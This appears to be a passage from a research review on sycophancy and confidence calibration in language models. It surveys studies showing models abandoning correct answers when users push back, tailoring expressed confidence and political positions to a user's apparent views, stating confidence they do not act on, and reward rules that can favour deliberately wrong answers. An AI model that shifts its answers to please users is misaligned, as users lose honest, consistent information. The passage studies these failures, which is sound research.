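Preference training isn't the only source of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, covering stages from pre-training to release. Using multiple-choice questions, they measured how strongly, in log-odds, a model favored its own answer over a wrong one, and how much suggesting the wrong answer reduced that lead. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the reduction is at least as large as the lead.

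Models already deferred to suggestions after pre-training alone. A professor's claim moved them more than a claim from a stranger who was usually wrong. Across models and datasets, the pre-trained and released versions ranked ten pairs of suggestions the same way in 196 of 200 cases. But not all of this was deference, since mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of the professor's claim.

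Later training made the models' leads roughly two to twenty times as large, usually with much smaller changes in accuracy. Released models therefore changed their answers less often when the question included a suggestion, even though the suggestion moved them no less. A low rate of changed answers can be a sign of general firmness, which makes a model less likely to change its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

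When researchers replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the pre-trained models mostly kept their answers. Released models abandoned more than half of their least firmly held answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. If the reply instead named a wrong answer, the later versions adopted it 61% to 100% of the time, compared with 12% to 52% when the original question included the same suggestion. Most of them gave up firmly held answers nearly as readily as weakly held ones, which suggests that they were complying with the user rather than weighing evidence.

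This habit appeared as soon as developers trained the models on example answers, before any training on preferences. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu 3 models, but in the OLMo 2 models it grew at every stage. So raters' preference for agreement can't fully explain it. The main tests covered models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that answered with a single letter, so models that reason before answering may behave differently.

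### Calibration after training

If training makes models firmer without making them much more accurate, it may also make them overconfident. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why this problem is smaller in models that have only been pre-trained. During pre-training, a model is penalized more when it gives the correct next word a lower probability. If it gave 90% to words that were correct only 70% of the time, it could reduce its average penalty by lowering those probabilities. A reward for pleasing raters doesn't correct overconfidence in this way.

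The best-known evidence is a chart in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, which shows that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training but less so after reinforcement learning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of a small Mistral model and finds that the one trained on preferences was significantly miscalibrated, while the pre-trained version and the one trained only on example answers were better calibrated.

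Newer studies find that training on example instructions can also worsen calibration. Researchers usually measure this with calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six models before and after such training. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points on average, but calibration error rose by 13.1. Putting the questions in a chat format added another 2.7 points to the error. Part of the reason may be that these models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes.

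The result also depends on how researchers measure confidence. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three models on three tests before and after instruction training. Calibration error rose in all nine comparisons when the researchers used the probabilities that the models gave to their answers, but it fell in six and rose in three when they asked the models to state a percentage. For example, Llama-3.1-8B got 82% of grade-school science questions right before and after training. Its average stated confidence rose from 49% to 90%, which replaced severe underconfidence with mild overconfidence and cut the error from 33 points to 8.5.

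The effect of instruction training on calibration also depends on the task. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested eight pairs of models on sorting users' requests by purpose, and instruction training worsened calibration in five pairs but improved it in three. Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error fell from 17 points to 7 on this task, but Proskurina and colleagues found that it rose from 4 points to 21 on a test of academic subjects. So developers can't assume that a model calibrated on one kind of question is calibrated on another.

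Sycophancy might contribute to poor calibration, but the direct evidence is weak. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with rewards for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for using confident language. Calibration error rose only from 9.7 points to 10.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). The training was short, and the model had often corrected the planted errors beforehand, so stronger training might have had a larger effect.

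Tests can encourage overconfidence even if raters don't. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular tests gave one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. Developers who choose training methods by these scores will favor models that guess.

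"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target in each question and basing the penalty for errors on it. For a target t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point by answering, so it should say "I don't know". With a 95% chance, it would average 0.5 points and should answer.

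### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers can also reward calibration during training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give both an answer and a confidence, q. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0, minus the squared difference between q and that result. This squared difference is known as the Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is:

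p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the model scores highest by stating its true chance of being right. The first term grows with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. If that answer has a 70% chance of being right, the model's expected score is 0.49 points for stating 0.7 but only 0.40 for claiming certainty.

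Some rules that reward calibration can also favor a deliberately wrong answer. If the penalty were logarithmic instead of squared, a model whose best answer had a 50% chance of being right would score −0.19 points on average. It could score 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that required facts from several paragraphs, and they removed some of those paragraphs. Ordinary training, which rewarded only correct answers, left a calibration error of 37 points. The new reward reduced it to 3, with accuracy of 62% instead of 63%. On mathematics, the error fell from 26 points to 10.

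The gains were smaller on six tests whose questions differed from those used in training. The average error on these tests was 40 points before training, 46 after ordinary training and 21 with the new reward. With an error of 21 points, a model's confidence is still a poor guide to how much to trust its answer. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence a model expresses while it reasons.

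Other methods repair calibration after preference training. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), further training reduced one model's calibration error from 20 points to 2. When the researchers trained only for calibration, the error was close to zero, but the model was useless because its accuracy fell to 25%, about what random guessing would achieve.

All these methods need questions with known answers. For the social media question, a developer could train a model on older disputes that larger studies have since settled, and hope that its calibration carries over to the unsettled one. The questions about meat and abortion have no comparable set of settled disputes to train on.

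A developer could instead treat raters' verdicts as the correct answers. If 60% of raters say that abortion should be legal, a model trained with the Brier score would do best by giving that verdict with a confidence of 0.6. Its confidence would then reflect the raters' disagreement, which it doesn't under the usual reward. But the 0.6 would be a forecast of how another rater would vote, not a measure of how confident the model is that the verdict is right.

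## Whether a model's words match how sure it is

A developer can train a model to give a confidence score, such as 0.6, with its answers, but most users judge its confidence from its wording. All four views assume that this wording can show how sure the model is. If an assistant becomes less confident because its trainers disagree, or as confident as the evidence warrants, users can tell only if its wording changes too. Even a reticent assistant has to state medical findings about abortion as firmly as the evidence supports, and a reporter has to show how reliable it considers a poll.

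### Three kinds of confidence

A model can have three different levels of confidence in the same answer. On a multiple-choice question, it might compute a probability of 60% for option B, state 90% when a user asks how sure it is, and write "It's probably B", which readers might take to mean about 70%.

Researchers can measure the first of these, internal confidence, on multiple-choice questions by taking the probabilities the model gives to the letters A to D and rescaling them to add up to 1. This works less well for answers in full sentences, because a fluent sentence can be probable whether or not it is true. Kadavath and colleagues introduced a way around this in 2022. They showed a model an answer, asked whether it was true or false, and divided the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False" (Matta, Naphade and Zou, *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in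 Large Language Models*, 2026). Large models judged their own knowledge reasonably well, according to the summary in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026). But those models are now several generations old.

Many companies don't release these probabilities, so researchers also ask a model the same question repeatedly. If seven of its ten answers are B, they count its confidence in B as 0.7. Matta and colleagues point out that this assumes variation in a model's answers reflects how unsure it is. The assumption is doubtful on contested questions. *MillStone* (2025) lists vegetarianism among the issues on which models took the "pro" side 100% of the time. Repeated sampling would count that as certainty, although training may only have amplified a narrow majority among raters.

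Stated confidence is the easiest to measure, because researchers just ask the model for a percentage or a label such as "very likely".

How confident an answer sounds depends on the reader. For *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (November 2026), Terranova, Birch and Ross asked native speakers of seven languages to read hedged answers and give the lowest and highest confidence that each might express. English speakers' ranges were about 23 percentage points wide on average, so even a single reader doesn't take a hedge to mean an exact number. Ratings also differed between languages. Japanese speakers, for example, rated the most confident phrases lower than speakers of the other languages did. A faithful translation could therefore change how sure an assistant sounds.

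Asking people about every sentence would be slow, so researchers often use another model as a judge. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the judge examples of hedged text with scores from studies of human readers, and the judge then scores new text the same way.

### How far apart they are

Terranova and colleagues compared these measures in 23 versions of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each language. The letter probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated sampling and then hedged prose. Stated percentages were the worst. They clustered at multiples of five, and some were below 25%, which is too low for a model's favorite among four options.

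Without answer options, the order changed. Average word probabilities had a calibration error of 54 points and hedged prose had 49, so neither was very useful. Larger models were better calibrated, which suggests these figures overstate the problem in leading assistants.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including several leading commercial ones. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be. In one test, the models guessed how long a person of a given age and sex would live, and estimated the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years of the actual age at death. The researchers calculated the true chance from US life tables. For the narrowest range, one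 year either side, the models' average estimate was 34%, but the true chance was under 10%.

Models trained to reason did much better on this test at matching their confidence to their accuracy. They averaged 53.5% confidence and 54.2% accuracy, while the others averaged 66.5% confidence and 52.8% accuracy. The general pattern is still worrying for contested questions because they are usually hard.

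Older chatbots also failed to learn from poor results. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which people and models estimated their scores before and after several tasks. People lowered their estimates after doing badly. Gemini predicted that it would recognize about 10 of 20 drawings, recognized fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had recognized 14.

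Stated confidence may not be mainly an estimate of accuracy. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence. The models later saw their answers again and chose whether to give them to a user or say "I don't know". In four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 51% to 68% of the time, where 50% is chance. The probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters did better, at 62% to 80%.

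The models' stated confidence was usually better at predicting which answers they would keep. That could happen because a model kept every answer above some level of stated confidence. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the letter probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted which answers the models would keep, but barely predicted which were right. Four reasoning models showed a similar pattern. So when a model says it is 90% sure, that may be a better sign that it will keep its answer than that the answer has a 90% chance of being right.

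Hedges would still be useful if a model gave each one a consistent meaning. A user could learn that one assistant's "perhaps" means 80% and another's means 50%. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this on 13 models and 11 datasets in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They measured a model's internal confidence in a sentence by generating more replies and counting how many didn't contradict it. They then averaged these figures for each hedge and used the averages to predict the model's confidence in new sentences.

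The predictions were off by an average of 8 to 16 points within one kind of task and 12 to 29 points across different tasks. For GPT-5, the error rose from 11 points to 26. Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order from task to task, but much of that consistency came from counting "no hedge" as one of the options. When that option was excluded, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Users of such models can therefore learn more from whether a sentence contains a hedge than from which hedge it contains.

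### Whether models act on the confidence they state

The scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed can also test whether a model acts on the confidence it states. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses λ points, a model should answer only when its confidence is at least λ / (1 + λ). This threshold is 50% when a wrong answer loses 1 point, 91% when it loses 10 and 99% when it loses 100.

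In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models the penalty for a wrong answer and varied it from 0.1 to 100. The models almost never declined to answer, however high the penalty was, and their stated confidence barely changed. The table shows results for four of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, with penalties of 10 or more. The scores are adjusted for the size of the penalty, and a model that never answered would get 0.

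| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit it | Score from the model's decisions | Score from following its stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning) | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next (reasoning) | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

All four models would have lost far less by applying the formula to their stated confidence. But they would have done even better by never answering, because they were often very confident in wrong answers. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

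These results may be consistent with Kumaran's, in which stated confidence predicted what models would do, because a model can stand by the answers it rates most highly and still fail to raise its standard when mistakes have worse consequences. How researchers offer the choice to decline also matters, since Kumaran's models withheld between 6% and 83% of their answers when they considered each one separately.

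An assistant's advice may not follow from its estimate. If it thinks there is a 70% chance that two drugs are safe together, it should tell the user to check with a pharmacist before taking them. Someone who only tested the 70% for calibration wouldn't notice if the assistant left out that advice.

### Drift during a conversation

A model's confidence can also change when a user asks it to say more. Harshavardhan asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 factual, technical and open-ended questions, then followed up with four neutral prompts, such as requests to elaborate or explain the reasoning. These follow-ups contained no new evidence or disagreement.

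Confidence on factual questions stayed the same. On open-ended questions, Claude's confidence fell by 9.4 points over the conversation, from about 87% to 78%, while GPT-5.2's rose by 2.6 points and Gemini's by 0.4. If this pattern is real, two users could get equally good arguments from an assistant but form different impressions of how sure it is, just because one asked more follow-up questions.

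The evidence is limited, though, because each model answered only five questions of each type, and only Claude, of the three models, had a statistically significant overall change. The study also reports large swings in calibration error. These swings are weak evidence about calibration because they came mainly from the open-ended questions, which Harshavardhan scored as right or wrong although they had no single correct answer. Persuasion by the user can also make calibration worse, according to *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026).

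### Confident contradiction on borderline cases

If a case is truly borderline, well-informed judges should be unsure about it. Two judges who are each 95% sure of opposite answers in case after case can't both be well calibrated, because only one of them can be right each time.

*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, October 2026) reports how four models classified conditions in rules as either checkable by a simple program or requiring judgment. A program can check that a company keeps its logs for 24 months, but deciding whether a disclosure is "adequate" takes judgment. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, with kappas of 0.92 to 0.99. On 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and guidance from FINRA, a US financial regulator, the kappas were only 0.20 to 0.50. GPT-4o classified 41 of these conditions as checkable by a program, while Llama 3.1 classified 145 that way.

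Some models also gave less consistent answers on disputed conditions. When Rhodes put neutral wording around a condition without changing its meaning, Claude Opus reversed its answer on 33% of the disputed conditions and 5% of the clear ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were 44% and 7%. Claude Sonnet and Llama weren't noticeably less stable on the disputed conditions in this test, although Sonnet was less stable on them when another model paraphrased the conditions.

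Rhodes concludes that the models were confidently wrong rather than suitably humble. That goes further than the evidence, because the instructions forbade hedging. A model that was 51% sure had to give the same flat label as one that was 99% sure, and one would expect reversals from a model near 50%. The models' tendency to err in opposite directions also disappeared in a smaller check against one person's classification of 53 whole rules. In that check, all the models leaned towards saying that rules required judgment, though they still disagreed with each other about as much as before.

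Even so, someone who saw only one answer wouldn't know that the case was borderline. A developer could find out by asking the question in several wordings and treating reversed answers as a sign of doubt. The assistant could then express that doubt instead of giving whichever answer came first.

Rhodes tried stricter instructions, adding a decision procedure and worked examples, which made the models unanimous on 71 conditions they had previously disputed. But judged against reference answers from another AI model, the answers they now agreed on were right only 58% of the time, compared with 89% when they had agreed without the extra guidance. Swapping the correct examples for other correct ones changed which disputes the models settled and raised the accuracy of the new agreements to 76%. Staff who write models' rules could likewise make several models give the same firm answer to a contested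 question without making that answer more reliable.

### Testing confidence without an outcome

Nobody can score calibration directly on a question that never resolves. Suppose an assistant has a confidence of 0.4 in the claim about social media and anxiety. Its squared error is 0.36 if the claim is true and 0.16 if it is false, but nobody knows which figure is correct. Having 1,000 more unresolved questions wouldn't help, so researchers must use indirect tests.

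One option is to test a model on questions that experts once disputed and later settled, such as whether bacteria cause most stomach ulcers. The answer to that question is in current models' training data, so a fair test needs either a model trained only on older text or a dispute that ended after the model's training. Settled questions are also likely to be the ones that evidence can settle most easily, so a model could be well calibrated on them and still be overconfident about disputes that last for generations.

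Testing a model on forecasts avoids the problem that it may have already read the answer, and the best AI forecasters now roughly match professionals. Many contested questions have a part that can be forecast. A model could estimate the chance that the next large trial will find an effect of social media above 0.2 standard deviations, or how a particular abortion ban will change the number of births. But a trial's result depends partly on its design, and the number of births has no bearing on the moral status of the fetus.

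Coherence tests don't need an outcome. If a model gives 0.7 to the social media claim and 0.5 to its negation, at least one number must be wrong, because the two should add up to 1. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) proposed this kind of test for cases where nobody can verify the answers. Models rarely pass exactly, so *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) allows for some random error before counting a violation. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), no more than 0.21% of the pairs of statements met every condition for coherence, but most would have needed only small corrections.

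The probabilities a model gives to competing answers should add up to 1, but whether they do can depend on how researchers ask. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, found that the probabilities seven recent models gave to a list of alternatives typically added up to within 0.02 of 1. Matta and colleagues instead had a smaller Qwen model answer each question 16 times and then rate its confidence in each answer separately. The total for the different answers differed from 1 by about 5 on average, because the model was nearly certain of almost everything it had said.

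A harder check breaks a question into parts. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that the main studies of social media are sound. It thinks an effect above 0.2 standard deviations is 60% likely if they are sound and 20% likely if they aren't. Its overall probability should then be:

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4

If a model says 0.7 when asked directly, but the probability calculated from its other answers is different, its answers are inconsistent. Potash ran this check on made-up cases, such as whether a factory would close given reports from more and less careful sources, and asked for each number separately. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were within two percentage points of the calculated ones on average. Claude Haiku 5.5's differed by 0.37 in log-odds, or about nine percentage points for probabilities near 50%.

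Potash's cases had known answers, so he could check whether incoherence was a sign of error. The two were correlated in every model, with coefficients between 0.40 and 0.62. This is partly automatic, since two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. But it means a large gap can indicate an unreliable answer even when nobody knows the right one. A small gap is less informative, because mistaken beliefs can be consistent too.

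A model's confidence should also stay the same when a user rewords a question. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps in Potash's main test. GLM's gaps went in both directions as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would remove much of the problem. Averaging wouldn't fix Gemini's gaps, because they tended to stay on the same side.

A model that always says 70% is perfectly stable, even though it ignores the question. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, therefore also test whether confidence changes when an answer's meaning does. They tried ten ways of measuring confidence on 11 models and found that most of the methods were stable but poor at distinguishing answers with different meanings. On the social media question, a model's confidence should barely change if the user writes "teenagers" instead of "adolescents". It should fall if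 the user raises the threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations, because an effect can pass the lower threshold without passing the higher one.

### Hedges that carry information

A hedge is informative only if the assistant uses it more often in some situations than in others. Suppose an assistant writes "this is a complex topic" in 90% of its answers to disputed questions and 90% of its answers to settled ones. Users can't learn from that phrase which kind of question they have asked. If the assistant writes "two large trials conflict" in 40% of its answers to disputed questions and 2% of its answers to settled ones, seeing that phrase makes the odds that the question is disputed 20 times higher.

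Counting hedges can't show whether a model's words match how sure it is. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) includes an audit that counts hedging words, under which a well-calibrated model should hedge on at least 67% of contested topics. An assistant could pass that test by adding "arguably" to every answer.

Some evidence suggests that models are cautious even when a situation seems clear. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared models' relationship advice with comments in an online community. The gap between them doubled from 0.17 for posts where at least half the comments favored leaving the relationship to 0.34 for posts where at least 80% did. If the models' caution had depended on how clear a case was, the gap should have shrunk as more commenters agreed. Commenters have heard only one side and may be wrong, so the caution could be sensible,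 but it wouldn't help a user tell an ordinary quarrel from a dangerous relationship.

"The effect of social media on teenagers is a complex topic, and experts hold a range of views" is an empty hedge, because the same could be said of nuclear power or school uniforms. A better version would state the illustrative confidence of 0.4: "Many studies link social media use to anxiety, but most can't show which causes which. I think there's about a 40% chance that the average effect is above 0.2 standard deviations."

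"Two large trials conflict" is informative, but an assistant can improve it by saying how the trials conflict and what it concludes from them. If the details were true, it could write, "Two large trials conflict. One found a clear rise in anxiety and the other found none, but the second lasted only a month, so I lean slightly towards the first."

A reticent assistant can do the same without giving a verdict. Instead of calling abortion a sensitive issue with many perspectives, it could write: "Good studies have measured the medical risks, so I'm confident about those. Studies can't settle the moral status of the fetus, and I'd rather not take a side on that."

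A hedge that says two trials conflict is much easier for users to check than one that says the topic is complex. The more specific hedge also gives the model more ways to be wrong, because it can invent a conflict between trials that never took place. A developer who rewards specific hedges therefore has to check the reasons as well as the confidence, or training may teach the model to make up convincing reasons for doubt.

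## Whether a model's confidence shifts to suit the user

A user's objection to an answer is sometimes a good reason for the assistant to become less confident. At other times the assistant gives way only because people like agreement and training can reward it. A single conversation may not show which has happened.

### When an objection is evidence

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how far a user's message should shift the assistant's confidence. The assistant should multiply its odds on a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the message if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose an assistant has a credence of 0.8 that two drugs are safe together, or odds of 4 to 1, and the user says they aren't. If people like this user are right on such questions 60% of the time, the objection divides the odds by 1.5, and the credence falls to 0.73.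 If the user is a pharmacologist who is right 90% of the time, it divides the odds by 9, and the credence falls to 0.31.

Both calculations assume that the user's opinion gives the assistant new information. On a public dispute, it usually gives very little. A model's training data already includes the opinions of many people who want abortion banned, so this user's agreement is almost no new evidence about whether they are right. But the user may have far more information than the assistant about their own symptoms, workplace or town.

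A user with a familiar opinion may still offer a new argument for it. If a user points out that a study of social media left out girls, the assistant can check this and should respond to it whoever the user is. Claims of expertise are harder to handle because the assistant usually can't confirm, for example, that a user is a pharmacologist. It should give such a claim some weight, but less than it would give a verified one.

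An assistant is sycophantic when it shifts its confidence toward a user's view by more than the user's evidence and reliability justify. None of the four views supports this. A conciliationist assistant would count the user's opinion as one more among many, and discount it if the user relied on the same sources as everyone else. An assistant that followed the evidence would need a reason to reassess that evidence before changing its confidence. A reticent assistant should withhold its verdict from every user, and a reporter should give every user the same poll results.

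### The user compared with a stranger

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tried to separate sycophancy from reasonable responses to opinion without needing to know the right answer. They asked models for the probability of an outcome when the prompt mentioned nobody's opinion, when it said that a person with a common first name believed the outcome would occur, and when it had the user say "I believe" it would. If a model's probability shifts equally for the named person and the user, the model may be treating any opinion as evidence, but a larger shift for the user is more suggestive of sycophancy.

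The tasks were to predict how conversations would end, judge whether actions were moral, and say whether behavior would be acceptable in a particular country. All six models in the main comparison moved significantly further when the user held the opinion than when a stranger did, but the difference varied widely. GPT-4o mini's log-odds rose by 0.32 for the stranger and by only another 0.08 for the user. Llama 3.2 3B's log-odds barely changed for the stranger but were 0.62 higher for the user, which is enough to turn 50% into 65%. Most of these models were small or are now old, so the sizes of the shifts are weak evidence about current assistants.

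The stranger is an imperfect control because a user who describes their own negotiation may have a better sense of how it will end than someone called Emma. An assistant could therefore reasonably give the user's opinion more weight.

Atwell and colleagues also checked whether each model's probabilities were consistent with one another. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance that an action is acceptable, and puts the probability of a further fact about the situation at 60% if the action is acceptable and 30% if it isn't. Learning that fact should double the odds from 2:3 to 4:3, which raises the probability to about 57%. A new estimate of 70% would be too large a shift, and 45% too small. The model's Bayesian error is the distance between its new estimate and 57%.

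When a model had already moved too far, a user who shared its conclusion generally increased the error. When it hadn't moved far enough, the user's opinion usually reduced the error by pushing the model in the right direction. For GPT-4o mini, the typical error rose by about 10 percentage points when the model had overshot and fell by about 10 when it had undershot. The researchers describe the improvement as being right for the wrong reason. Their calculation of the correct answer gives the user's opinion no weight, which is too strict if the user is well informed.

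They then trained Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent answers. The extra shift for the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12, so the model no longer favored the user's opinion much over a stranger's. But the shift for a stranger's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66.

### The Pander Score

Atwell and colleagues asked for percentages, but users mostly read prose. Botas and colleagues developed the Pander Score, which measures how far the confidence in a model's prose follows the user's apparent belief. They started with 349 claims from seven areas: social science, natural science, history, morality, nutrition and health, the paranormal, and politics. For each claim, two AI models wrote about 32 messages that a real user might send. Some sounded sceptical, some neutral and some convinced. For example, a sceptical parent might ask whether the panic about social media is overblown, while a convinced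 one might ask how to explain to a school board the damage social media does.

Eighteen models replied to the messages, producing about 201,000 answers. Two AI judges then read the messages and answers separately and used the fair-bet test to estimate the confidence each expressed. The researchers averaged the two judges' estimates and discarded cases where the estimates differed by more than 0.2. They also removed messages for which the truth of the claim didn't clearly matter and messages that contained substantial new evidence, because a model could rationally respond to that evidence.

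For each claim and model, they fitted a straight line:

model's log-odds = a + b × user's log-odds

The intercept, a, is the confidence the model expresses to a neutral user, since a credence of 0.5 has log-odds of zero. The slope, b, is zero if the model expresses the same confidence to everyone. The Pander Score is the average slope over all the claims, multiplied by 100.

GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored +28 in conversation, a slope of 0.28. Suppose it would express 0.5 to a neutral user. If a user seems to have a credence of 0.9, which is 2.20 in log-odds, the model's log-odds rise by 0.28 × 2.20 = 0.62, and the user hears about 0.65. A user at 0.1 hears about 0.35. If the neutral answer were 0.4, as in the illustration for the social media question, the user at 0.9 would hear that a large effect is more likely than not (0.55), and the user at 0.1 would hear that it is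 unlikely (0.26).

The believer's message multiplied the model's odds by about 1.85. That shift would be rational if users who leaned one way were right about 65% of the time because of evidence the model hadn't already considered. That assumption is hard to defend for public questions when the messages contain no new evidence.

The table gives scores for the eight developers' leading models as of August 2026. The moral and political columns cover conversation only.

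| Model | Conversation, all topics | Moral claims | Political claims | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | +1 | +17 | +2 | +19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | +5 | +20 | +4 | +17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +7 | +22 | +9 | +18 |
| Kimi K3 | +7 | +20 | +4 | +24 |
| Grok 4.6 | +14 | +37 | +16 | +34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +16 | +39 | +14 | +65 |
| Inkling | +18 | +29 | +18 | +45 |
| GLM-5.2 | +28 | +36 | +24 | +70 |

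Across the 18 models, which included older and smaller ones, scores ranged from −4 to +35 in conversation and from +12 to +84 under instruction. Every model shifted toward the user more on moral claims than on political ones. Developers' work on political bias may partly explain this, but that can't be confirmed from the scores. Claude Fable 5 seems almost unaffected by users overall, but its score on moral claims implies that a neutral confidence of 0.5 would become about 0.59 for a user at 0.9 and 0.41 for a user at 0.1.

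When users give an instruction, they request a piece of work rather than an opinion, and they often take a claim for granted. Going along with the claim can be harmless. Someone who wants talking points for a debate in favor of school uniforms doesn't need to hear the model's doubts, but a doctor who has misread a patient's symptoms and asks for a report recommending discharge does. The researchers therefore scored only instructions for which a false premise would clearly matter. With a slope of 0.70, a model that would express a confidence of 0.5 to a neutral user writes a text that expresses 0.82 for a user whose confidence is 0.9.

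A model can correct a false claim in a request and still do the task. When one user wanted a sign that included an exaggerated health claim, Grok 4.6 repeated the exaggerated number, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign with a corrected one.

Botas and colleagues compared their AI judges with people recruited online. The median human estimate correlated with the judges' at 0.77 for answers and 0.83 for users' messages. For answers, the judges were better than a single person at predicting what the other people thought. But reading prose as a bet is an unfamiliar task, and many people skimmed. The researchers used only the 45% of answer ratings that came from people who passed both attention checks.

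The ranking of the models is more reliable than the exact scores. In conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on messages written by GPT-5.4 mini than on those written by Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Fable 5's +1 is an average over both sets, and other wording could produce a higher figure. The test used only single messages in English.

### Who gets an answer

Timoneda studied 7,500 longer conversations with six systems. A scripted user first sent seven messages expressing a randomly assigned political position, such as strongly conservative or moderately liberal on abortion. The user then asked a direct question and two follow-ups without indicating which answer they wanted. Some users skipped the opening messages and revealed nothing about their politics. Because the positions were assigned at random, consistent differences between the answers must come from what the users had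 said about themselves.

Two AI judges decided whether each answer took a position and, if so, placed it on a scale from 0 to 10. For abortion, 0 meant illegal in all cases and 10 meant legal in all cases. GPT-5.5 rarely declined to take a position, and its answers averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users, 6.8 for users who had revealed nothing, and 4.8 for strongly conservative users.

DeepSeek V4 Flash declined about three-quarters of the time. When it answered, it averaged 8.2 for strong liberals and 0.1 for strong conservatives, a much larger difference than GPT-5.5's. Grok 4.3 averaged 4.1 and 0.1, so its answers leaned towards restriction even for liberals. Mistral Small 3.2 stayed on the liberal side for everyone, averaging 8.4 and 6.7. Gemma 4 declined all 900 times.

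With Claude Opus 4.8, the main difference was in which users it took a position with. It did so in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3% of its answers to everyone else. Its positions were moderate on average and shifted slightly towards the user's views, but that shift is uncertain because it is based on 65 answers and failed one of Timoneda's robustness checks. The difference in how often it took a position is clearer. A policy of reticence isn't neutral if the model breaks it mostly for one group, even if everything it tells that group is balanced.

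When Grok 3 answered questions about abortion in February 2026, it moved towards both liberal and conservative users, scoring 9.2 for strong liberals. In July, Grok 4.3 still moved towards conservatives but no longer towards liberals. Counting every refusal as a 5 hides most of this change, because the average then falls only from 5.10 to 4.72. We can't tell from Timoneda's data whether the developer, xAI, intended the change.

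Some systems also revealed a leaning before the user asked for their view. In an exploratory analysis, Timoneda scored the replies to the user's opening statements about abortion. By the last statement, DeepSeek's replies averaged 6.9 for strong liberals and 2.9 for strong conservatives, although it then usually declined to answer the direct question. Claude's replies stayed at the midpoint for three statements, then leaned towards the strong conservatives' view in the fourth, while still arguing for exceptions such as ectopic pregnancy. A developer who wants a reticent assistant therefore has to check the whole conversation.

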